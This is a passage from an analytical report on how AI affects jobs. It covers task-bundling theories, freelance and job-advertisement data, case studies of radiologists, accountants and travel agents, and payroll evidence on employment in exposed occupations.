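These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show that people skip the checks in the middle of a chain, which is where the savings come from. The labels in the Claude data separate automated tasks from assisted ones but don't reflect where a task falls in the workflow, so the economists counted both as AI use. They didn't test whether firms have redrawn jobs, because they think it is too early for that to show in the data.

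### How a job can become wider

*Chaining Tasks* uses the example of a professor wiping the board to explain why highly paid workers do some chores themselves. A university could pay someone else less to do it, but the professor would have to find that person and wait in the middle of a lecture. If AI turns a skilled task into a chore, the task might move to a neighbouring job for the same reason.

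In the paper's example of job design, three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing over the work takes 3 units after the first task and 0.5 after the second. Pay again depends on the total skill a job requires, and the cheapest arrangement gives the first two tasks to one person and the third to another.

Now suppose that AI changes just one of the tasks. The following figures are illustrative and use the paper's cost formula.

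| | Three specialists | First two tasks together | One person does all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 18.5 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| AI cuts the skill needed for task 1 from 3 to 1 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| AI reduces task 3 to a quick check (skill 0.2, time 0.2) | 14.5 | 14.0 | 13.4 |

If AI makes the first task easier, the firm splits the job that combined it with the second. The worker on the first task now earns less, so the long hand-off also costs less. If AI reduces the third task to a quick check, the firm gives all the tasks to one person, because explaining the work to someone else would cost more than doing the check.

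AI can therefore make jobs narrower or wider, depending on which task it changes. It may also make hand-offs quicker by summarising what has been done, which favours narrower jobs. The economists make no general prediction about the breadth of jobs, and say that researchers would have to measure how much skill and time AI removes and how much coordination it leaves. They compare their hand-off cost to Garicano, Li and Wu's unbundling cost. The main difference is that a firm in the economists' model can add tasks to a person's job as well as remove them.

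Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* focuses on what Gans calls context loss, which occurs when somebody takes over half-finished work and has to reconstruct what the previous person knew. An employer can avoid this by giving both tasks to the more expert worker, but then pays an expert's wage for easy work. Employers decide which tasks belong in the same job by weighing context loss against the extra wages.

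Suppose a photographer earns 2 an hour and an assistant earns 1. Either of them can retouch a family's pictures in an hour, but the assistant first needs an hour and a quarter to find out what the family wanted. Retouching therefore costs 2 with the photographer and 2.25 with the assistant, so the photographer does it. Then the studio starts using AI to record and summarize each session, which cuts the assistant's preparation to half an hour. Retouching now costs 1.5 with the assistant, so the assistant takes it over. This narrows the photographer's job and widens the assistant's, although AI has not taken over either of their tasks.

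Next, the studio buys a retouching program that needs 12 minutes of guidance from somebody who knows what the family wanted. The photographer can provide this at a cost of 0.4. Using the assistant would cost 0.7, because the assistant would still have to read the summary first. The photographer therefore takes the retouching back, and if the assistant did nothing else, the assistant's job disappears.

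In this example, bundling protects the photographer's job at the assistant's expense, which a model with only one worker can't show. A study of photographers alone would find that AI had helped them and that their job was a strong bundle. The result also depends on how well AI passes on context. If the assistant could absorb the summary in less than 12 minutes, it would be cheaper to have the assistant guide the program.

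Gans also finds that small improvements in AI can noticeably change what people do while saving employers very little. When the boundary between two jobs is already close to the best place, moving it slightly barely changes costs. If the cost of a misplaced boundary rises with the square of the error, misplacing half the tasks costs 25 times as much as misplacing a tenth. Savings could therefore be a poor sign of early changes in jobs. This doesn't apply when AI removes a whole job or arrives with a standardised interface that anyone can use, because the work is then reorganised in one large step.

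*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* was mainly about pay in its original version of May 2026. Employers who break up a job have to decide how to combine the tasks that remain, and their choice determines which skills they pay for. Gans's essay for EIG gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read images. The hospital could ask one senior doctor to advise other physicians and supervise the AI, or give the supervision to a specialist. Skill at supervising AI might have added nothing to the doctor's pay before, but it could now matter a great deal.

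This can mislead researchers who estimate the effect of exposure on wages as if each job still had its old tasks. Gans shows that they may even get the direction of the effect wrong. If employers in exposed occupations also tend to create specialist roles, the extra pay for specialists will look like an effect of exposure. Gans finds no general rule for correcting the error, so researchers need to observe how employers have regrouped the work.

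### What freelance clients ask for

Freelance marketplaces are convenient for studying how tasks are regrouped, since a client can combine them differently in every new project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which researchers at OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, compares AI-related postings on Upwork with other postings. A language model classified a posting as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. The researchers also grouped more than 3,000 activity descriptions into more than 400 standard tasks.

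AI-related postings contained 3.35 tasks on average, compared with 3.19 in other postings. They were less likely to have one or two tasks and more likely to have three or four, but no more likely to have five or more. The difference is small, and because it compares two kinds of project from the same period, it doesn't show that any existing kind of project has grown.

AI-related postings differed more from other postings in how they combined tasks. The researchers called a pair of tasks uncommon if fewer than 200 postings had included both before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in an average AI-related posting and 2.4% in an average posting of another kind. The difference remained when they compared postings with similar numbers of tasks in the same category and month. It was largest in generative AI and creative work, where a client might ask for AI-generated video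 together with editing and motion graphics.

Much of this novelty comes from the AI tasks themselves. The study's appendix separates pairs that include an AI task from pairs of two traditional tasks. Within AI-related postings, only 3.4% of the traditional pairs were uncommon, or 2.2% under a second definition of an AI task. That is close to the 2.4% for other postings, although the two calculations weight postings differently. The researchers warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused clients to recombine traditional tasks. So far, clients seem mostly to be adding AI work to otherwise familiar projects.

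Budgets for fixed-price projects are 52% larger when the work is AI-related, after adjusting for category and month, and about 70% larger before adjusting. For hourly work, the adjusted posted rate is only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. If fixed-price projects are similar, the extra hours and slightly higher rate would make the total bill about 43% larger. Most of the budget gap therefore probably reflects more work, and little of it reflects better pay for the same work.

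The study also compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do on Upwork. If ChatGPT were replacing freelancers, categories of work where people used it relatively often would lose share on Upwork, and categories where they used it less would gain share. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories followed this pattern. Content writing was one of the categories that most clearly lost share. A client who ordered a single article had already separated that task from other work, so replacing the freelancer with ChatGPT did not require breaking up a bundle.

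Some people may be using AI to widen their own jobs. Earlier OpenAI research that the study cites looked at work-related ChatGPT messages that it could match to a particular occupation's tasks. In 43.5% of them, the task traditionally belonged to an occupation other than the user's, as when an accountant asks for help with a web page. The messages show what people attempt, though, not whether those tasks become a regular part of their jobs.

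The researchers call their comparisons descriptive, so the findings don't show that AI caused the differences. Clients with AI-related projects may be more ambitious or have more money. Freelance projects also differ from jobs, because a client can buy an unusual combination of tasks once without having to find someone to do it every week. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so the conclusion that AI leads to bigger freelance projects suits both companies.

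### What Chinese employers advertise

Advertisements for ordinary jobs are closer to what the bundle theories describe. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 752.6 million advertisements posted on five Chinese recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. They identified 44,479 tasks and scored how far a language model could take over each one. They separated tasks from qualifications and other requirements for applicants, which earlier research often mixed together.

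If employers were removing tasks from weak bundles, advertisements for a given occupation should gradually mention fewer of the tasks that AI can do. Chen and colleagues found that occupations with many exposed tasks lost a large share of advertisements, but the mix of tasks within the surviving occupations did not change on average. The exposed tasks declined more slowly than the occupations that contained most of them, because other occupations also use them.

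This looks more like the simple exposure story than narrowing or rebundling, because exposed occupations shrink while the contents of jobs stay much the same. But Chen and colleagues say that the business cycle could explain the pattern as well as technology could. An average can also show little change when some employers narrow a job and others widen it, and employers may change the work long before they change their job advertisements.

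The wording of advertisements also makes new bundles harder to identify. The 752.6 million advertisements contain only 116 million different job descriptions, because employers reuse the same text across cities, months and platforms. When two tasks start to appear together, employers may have reorganised the work or only changed their standard text. A company that added a line about using AI tools to all its advertisements would create hundreds of new task pairs in the data without changing what anyone does.

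## Radiologists, accountants and travel agents as test cases

Garicano and the journalists who write about his work illustrate the bundle argument with radiologists, accountants and travel agents. Computers can do much of the work in all three occupations. The United States has lost most of its travel agents, but it still has plenty of accountants and has more radiologists than it had ten years ago.

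### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected AI to do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, quotes him comparing radiologists to a coyote that has gone over the edge of a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

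Hinton was right about much of the technology. US regulators have approved more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology, according to The Atlantic, and some find injuries or diseases more accurately than specialists do. But the magazine reports that the number of radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, and their average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third in that time, so real pay is up by about a fifth.

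The growth in the number of radiologists is weak evidence of demand. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports almost the same percentage increase, 17.3%, for a different period, with the number of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients rising from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase is small relative to the population, from 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

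Ben West points out in a blog post, *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, that the number of radiologists depends heavily on how many training places hospitals offer. Weaker demand might therefore not reduce the number for years, he argues, but it would lower radiologists' pay. But pay has risen and vacancy rates are near their all-time highs, so demand has probably grown faster than supply.

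### What a patient's history adds to the scan

Garicano uses radiology in his Silicon Continent essay as an example of spillovers between tasks. He writes that a radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. If so, a hospital that gave the scan to AI and left the other tasks to a person would get worse readings.

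Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested part of this. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and showed them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, and others with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each reading with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

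The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical histories reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own estimates towards the AI's and worked about 4% more slowly, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when they gave a disease a low probability and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one.

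Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. In the model that best fits their data, a radiologist combines the evidence roughly as follows, where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a disease is present:

final log-odds = 0.88 × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading) + 0.26 × (evidence from the AI).

An ideal reader would give both a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 50% likely, and the AI supplies new evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. The radiologist should move to 90%, but one who gives that evidence a weight of 0.26 moves only to 64%. The radiologists' other mistake was to count the same evidence twice. They treated the AI's warning as independent of what they had seen themselves, but the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so when both notice a shadow, the warning is partly old information.

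The researchers then calculated who should look for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can indicate pneumonia. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs much more, people should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate.

This supports Garicano's claim that context improves a reading, but not his claim that the reader should be the person who gathered it. The radiologists in the experiment got the context in writing and never met the patients. A hospital could in principle send the same notes to an AI. Agarwal and colleagues' AI did not use such notes because privacy rules and practical obstacles make them hard to collect for training.

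The best arrangement in the experiment gives some X-rays to AI and others to people, a division of work that the two-task model doesn't include. A radiologist would still do every kind of task, but for fewer patients. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and a better one would presumably be given a larger share of the X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues add that people and AI could compete for particular diagnoses and still complement each other in the whole job, which contains many other tasks.

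### Mammograms

AI assistance has worked better in breast screening, though not at first. The US government approved an early form of computer-aided detection in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics were using it for about 74% of mammograms. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article for the magazine Works in Progress, the researcher Deena Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which those that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

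Modern AI did much better in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. AI-assisted screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and it caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, equivalent to going from two readings per woman to about 1.1.

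In the trial, AI assisted the people who read mammograms but did not replace them. But screening programmes invite women by age, so cheaper readings will not lead to many more mammograms. Because demand is so inelastic, a programme that reads every mammogram with 44% less work needs fewer radiologist hours, even though no one has split up the job. The family photographers were in the same position when demand elasticity was below 1.

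### How much of the job is reading scans

Mousa points out that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing orders for scans. If AI took over all the reading, these radiologists would still have nearly two thirds of their work.

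A reader commenting on the article at Works in Progress objected that this average describes few radiologists. Conversations with colleagues took up only about 18% of the time. Most of the remainder was teaching and interventional radiology (using scans to guide procedures such as placing a stent), and many radiologists do neither.

The share of US radiologists who do no interventional work rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Hospitals have also long sent scans to remote companies like those that Agarwal and colleagues recruited from. A radiologist who reads scans from home all day has something close to a single-task job, with little else in it to keep the reading from being handed to AI. Radiologists' jobs therefore include both strong and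 weak bundles, and weak ones were becoming more common before AI could read scans well.

### Law, insurance and billing

West argues that radiology is a poor guide to other occupations because US law and payment rules protect it. Patients can't legally hire software in place of a doctor to read their scans. West looked at a random sample of ten AI radiology products, and patients on their own could not legally use any of them. Only one had a billing code that let a clinic charge for its use, and only if a person also did some of the work. A clinic that replaced its radiologists with software would save their wages but lose much of the income their work brings in.

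Insurance is another obstacle. According to Mousa, malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Regulators also demand much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that helps a doctor. Some hospital managers say openly that this stops them from replacing radiologists. In AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk -- it moves it to patients*, Rishi Seth of the software company Rad AI quotes Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying that the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". Seth disagrees, arguing that radiologists exercise judgement as well as analyse images.

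These rules could explain why radiologists have survived even if their tasks were easy to separate. Narayanan, in the comment that Willison reposted, says he knows of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, and he takes the profession's growth as a sign that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues did find such a task, reading X-rays on which the AI was unsure, but they tested an old AI. If Narayanan is right about current systems, the law could still protect radiologists but bundling could not, because a bundle protects a worker only while some task in it needs a person.

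But West's argument explains only why AI doesn't read scans without a doctor. Even if the law requires a doctor to read each scan, AI could still have made many radiologists unnecessary by helping the others read more scans in a day. It hasn't, which suggests that AI has saved little time in practice or that demand for scans has grown.

There is evidence for both. Agarwal and colleagues found no time savings, and Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Demand also grew when hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made reading faster. Radiologists at Vancouver General read 98% more CT scans within a year of the switch, and none lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. The population is also ageing, and researchers expect the use of imaging to keep growing until 2055, according to HealthDay's *Current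 Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025). In Nevada, which has nine radiologists per 100,000 residents, Fox News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026) reports that clinics use AI for administrative work while doctors keep the final say on diagnoses.

### A company that needed fewer radiologists

iKang Healthcare, a Chinese company that provides annual check-ups, mainly for employers, has cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe how. (Jin Li also co-wrote the bundle paper.) Each of the company's 150 or so branches used to have two or three radiologists, who read that branch's scans. Now an AI reads every scan first and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centres, reads the whole scan and makes the final judgement.

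The company still handles about 8 million images a year, so each radiologist now reads about 50,000 instead of 20,000. iKang estimates that AI halved the time per scan. If its radiologists were fully busy before, that would account for 200 of the 240 jobs that disappeared. The reorganisation would have to account for the other 40, for example because a regional centre can share work between quiet and busy branches. iKang also says it misses fewer diagnoses, and it has raised the remaining radiologists' pay.

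In the two-task model, this is assisting AI, since a person still reads every scan. The jobs disappeared because demand did not grow. A company that buys each employee one check-up a year does not need a second one when scans become cheaper to read. West's legal barriers would not have prevented the cuts, because a doctor still reviews every image. So the difference between iKang and American hospitals could come mostly from demand rather than from how separable the tasks are.

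The case also suggests that the person who reads a scan doesn't have to be the one who knows the patient. Even before AI, iKang's radiologists only noted what they saw in the image. A general physician combined their notes with the patient's other clinical information and wrote the report. The company had already separated the tasks that Garicano says belong together, which made it easy to move the reading to another city.

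Gong and colleagues claim more in their title than their evidence supports. iKang considered ability, error rates and attitude as well as seniority when choosing which radiologists to keep. The case study says only that those who stayed tended to be more experienced, and it gives no figures for how many junior and senior radiologists left. The pattern resembles a result in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, where an expert's job survives and a less expert one disappears, but at iKang the two groups had the same job and the same qualifications. The numbers come from the company, and Gong and colleagues do not compare it with a similar company that did not use AI.

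### Accountants and bookkeepers

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that computers could take over the work of accountants and auditors. Garicano contrasts this with the latest US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The country has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of $81,680. By 2034, the Bureau expects their number to grow by 5% and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%.

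Garicano calls the clerk's work of recording transactions and reconciling ledgers a weak bundle. He considers the accountant's job a strong bundle because accountants work out how tax law applies to a particular client, sign audits that banks and regulators rely on, and are legally responsible for those audits.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 98%, almost the same as accountants. The pair is a better test than radiology because the two jobs were about equally exposed but their expected outcomes differ. However, Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible over perhaps a decade or two, and did not forecast how many accountants there would be in 2023. A large accounting profession in 2026 therefore doesn't show that their estimate was wrong.

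The growth and decline that Garicano cites are also still projections. The Bureau's economists presumably thought about which accounting tasks software would take over, much as Garicano did, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence. The gap between the projected growth and decline is modest, at 11 percentage points over ten years. The Bureau expects radiology to grow by 5%, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

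Several other explanations fit the accounting figures equally well. The law requires many companies to have their accounts audited, which creates demand for accountants whether or not their work can be split. Autor and Thompson attribute the decline in accounting clerks to the greater expertise that the remaining work requires, and their model does not include separation costs.

The number of accountants may also be growing partly because they are taking over clerks' work. If software reduces an afternoon of reconciling ledgers to a ten-minute check, the accountant may do the check herself, and the firm may not replace a clerk who retires. An economist who looked at each occupation separately would see a strong bundle in accounting and a weak one in clerical work, and would miss that a task had moved between them.

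The clerk's job exists because firms found it worthwhile to separate recording from interpretation. Someone judging the whole of accounting a century ago might therefore have called it a weak bundle. The work Garicano calls a strong bundle is what remained after that split, so it isn't surprising that it has been harder to split again.

### Travel agents

Online booking reached travel agents long before generative AI, so they are a test case for software that can take over a task, not for AI specifically. Garicano cites figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics showing that employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The figures also show that average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

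According to Garicano, travel agents lost the work of searching for flights and issuing tickets because travellers could easily separate it from the rest of the job. The agents who stayed moved upmarket, charged fees for planning trips, and joined networks that get their clients upgrades. He writes that they earn more per hour because automation took over the weakly bundled part of their job and left them the strongly bundled part.

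The earnings could have risen without a raise for anyone, if the lower-paid agents left. Take the private-sector average as 100, and suppose that 100 people worked at travel agencies in 2000 and earned 87 on average. Forty of them stay and earn 99, exactly as they did before. The 60 who leave must then have earned 79 on average, because

0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 79 = 87.

A 20% gap between those who stay and those who leave is ordinary, and could easily exist between an agent who arranges business travel for large companies and one who sells package holidays at a counter. On these numbers, the entire rise would come from a change in who works at travel agencies.

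Official survey data suggest that travel agents' pay rose at least partly because low-paid agents left. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows that the median full-time travel agent earned $495 a week in 2000 and $589 in 2003, a rise of 19%. The median for all full-time workers rose by about 8%. Over the same period, the number of women working full time as travel agents fell from 79,000 to 50,000, according to another FRED table. Agents had little time to build a luxury clientele by 2003, so the early rise looks more like the effect of low-paid agents leaving. However, the survey includes few travel agents, and its estimates fluctuate. The count of women fell to 39,000 in 2006 and was back at 60,000 a year later.

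Tedeschi's earnings figures have other weaknesses as evidence about agents. They cover everyone who works at a travel agency, including managers and technical staff. They are also weekly, so they would rise if part-timers left or people worked longer hours, and they don't establish Garicano's claim about pay per hour. Agents' own pay remains moderate, with a median of $50,160 a year in May 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

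The fall in employment is better evidence for the bundle argument, since the technology did not force travellers to stop using agents for the rest of the trip. But travel also collapsed after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2002 the big US airlines stopped paying agents a basic commission on tickets. Online booking probably made this easier for the airlines, so the commission cut may be more a part of the job's unbundling than a separate cause.

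Travellers also took on some of the agent's work themselves, without pay, such as comparing flights. This unbundling cost doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and a family that dislikes doing the work may return to an agent. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* reports that the number of travel agents on LinkedIn rose by 63% between 2024 and 2025. But that number can include people who arrange a few trips a year for friends, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little or no change in travel agents' employment between 2025 and 2035.

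### Whether anyone could have classified them in advance

The three occupations refute the claim that high exposure always destroys jobs, since one counterexample is enough. They are much weaker evidence that bundling explains what happened to them. Garicano already knew the outcomes for accountants and travel agents when he wrote about them, and each outcome has another possible explanation. He could also have chosen other examples, and someone arguing the opposite could look for strong bundles that shrank.

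A fairer test is to ask what a careful observer would have predicted, knowing only how people already divided the work and what the law required.

| Occupation and date | What an observer could see | Likely classification | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radiologists, 2016 | Remote companies read scans for hospitals from images and written notes | Weak for reading scans, though the law requires a doctor | Numbers and pay rose |
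| Accountants, 2013 | The law requires a qualified person to sign audits, and clerks already do much of the recording | Strong | Still numerous, with growth of 5% projected |
| Bookkeeping clerks, 2013 | Firms already give the recording of transactions to separate staff | Weak, or close to a single task | Decline of 6% projected |
| US travel agents, 1995 | Airlines already sell tickets by telephone without an agent | Weak for booking | Employment fell by more than 60% |

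The observer would have been right about travel agents and probably about the two accounting jobs, but wrong about radiologists. Remote reading of scans was already common, which is a good sign that hospitals could separate it from the rest of the job, yet American radiologists prospered. An observer who had also considered demand and the law might have got the right answer, but mostly because of those two factors.

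Exposure scores would have done worse than the bundle argument on these occupations. AI Job Watch's *Travel Agents*, a page on a site that rates occupations by risk, lists Frey and Osborne's score for travel agents as 9.9%, about a tenth of the accountants' score. By the time Frey and Osborne gave that score, the number of agents had already fallen by nearly half, according to The Hustle. If that count is comparable with Tedeschi's, the occupation has since lost at least another fifth of its jobs. But it is easy to find a few wrong scores in a list of 702 occupations, so this comparison favours the bundle argument only slightly.

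The classification also depends on how finely the observer divides an occupation. Garicano describes the travel agent's job as having a weak part, which disappeared, and a strong part, which remained. Nearly every job that has lost some of its tasks will fit that description afterwards. An observer in 1995 would have had to identify the two parts in advance, and might well have put hotel recommendations among the tasks that needed a person, before guest-review websites existed.

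Forecasters have begun to publish classifications that others can check later. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 US occupations by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. OpenAI says that exposure to AI alone is not a forecast, so it also considers whether customers want a person, whether institutions need somebody to hold accountable, and whether lower costs would increase demand. These factors resemble the rival explanations of the radiologist and accountant cases. Researchers could test whether advance ratings of separation costs predict outcomes better than OpenAI's classification.

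## What labour-market data show so far

If Garicano, Li and Wu are right, exposure scores alone should predict employment poorly, because they leave out the cost of separating a job's tasks. Three occupations are too few to test this, but researchers can compare hundreds using payroll records and national surveys. They find that exposure has so far predicted employment poorly overall but better for people in their early twenties.

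### Employment in exposed occupations

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group.

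The Budget Lab at Yale is a policy research centre that uses public data. Its first report in 2025 found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady for 33 months, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues find that exposed workers gained on average relative to others, particularly in occupations where firms do their own AI research and development.

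These averages could hide large gains and losses that cancel out. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared employment changes in US occupations between 2019 and 2024 with Frey and Osborne's old automation scores and with newer scores based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot. On average, employment fell in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated as high or moderate risk and rose in the low-risk ones. But the researchers reported substantial gains and losses in all three groups when they presented the results at the Chicago Fed. Management analysts and web developers both scored 35% for AI applicability, and employment in each occupation grew by more than a quarter.

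The wide variation among similarly rated occupations means that something besides the ratings matters a great deal. Separation costs might explain some of the variation, but the period also includes the pandemic, which helped some occupations and hurt others for reasons unrelated to AI.

Offshoring provides a precedent. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) describes a prominent attempt to identify the jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The bundle argument would have been a reason to doubt that forecast too, because a company that sends a task abroad has to separate it from the work that stays at home.

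### Exposure scores and actual AI use

Exposure might also forecast employment poorly because many people in exposed occupations hardly use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, tested how well exposure scores predict use. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked a total of almost 14,000 American workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important work activities, and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for.

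Among the exposure scores tested, the best explains 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations and the worst explains 5%. Across individual tasks, the scores explain 7% to 44%. Clerical workers tend to use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. People with a lot of autonomy at work tend to use it more.

AI use also varies among people who do the same work. Adoption exceeds 20% in four out of five occupations, but it exceeds 70% in only one in six occupations and in no task. An exposure score can't explain why one accountant uses AI and another doesn't.

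These results weaken the other studies as evidence for the bundle argument. If exposure predicts only part of AI use, it would predict job losses poorly even if every job were easy to split. The results also raise doubts about replacing exposure scores with records of what people ask chatbots, as several employment studies do. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in one dataset count as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list editing as a task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a legal document, and software that processes only the conversation can't identify what the editing was for.

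Bick and colleagues also asked which activities people do, so their survey gives early evidence on whether jobs are narrowing. Each activity's share of all reported work was almost the same in every survey, with correlations of about 0.98 between the November 2025 survey and the other three. Bick and colleagues treat this as a sign that the survey is reliable. It also suggests that AI did not cause a broad, rapid change in what jobs contain during those nine months, though a few occupations could have lost a task without lowering the correlations much.

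### The gap between younger and older workers

In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown by 10% everywhere, it would now be at 110% of its starting level in the exposed occupations. It is at 89%, which is 19% lower. On the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The first version of the study, published in August 2025, led with 13%, but that figure came from a calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.)

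Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An accountant aged 24 has the same exposure score as one aged 44, so the score can't have been a good forecast for both. This is the strongest evidence in the payroll data that exposure alone isn't enough to predict changes in employment.

Young people would suffer most if employers simply hired less, so their losses alone don't show that junior jobs are weak bundles and senior jobs are strong ones. The Financial Times drew that conclusion about software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from hiring and that young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them in their early twenties and depend on firms hiring then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this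 explains the whole gap, because they find a similar one in jobs that don't require a degree.

They also use Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to compare handing a task to the AI with working on it together. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in how much people handed over tasks. Working with the AI had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

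This looks like the distinction between autonomous and assisting AI, and is the closest these data come to the bundle argument. However, the labels describe conversations, not jobs. Someone who asks Claude to write a whole report and presents it to a client has handed over the writing in Anthropic's sense, but still has the same job. An employer has unbundled the job only when the person who presents the report is no longer responsible for producing it.

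### Doubts about the payroll results

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They test other explanations by comparing occupations that are otherwise similar. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth, percentage points |
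|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, and the last estimate could be due to chance. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's effect. The data can't separate these two possibilities.

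Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, cited in a Brookings research review, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit that timing better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also calculate that exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so a return to normal accounts for less than half of the fall. Their adjustment for interest rates is less convincing than the −18 in the table suggests, because it relies on how occupations responded before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

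The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both are above 20 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. Using another government survey, the Dallas Fed found that workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell slightly as a share of employment, from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

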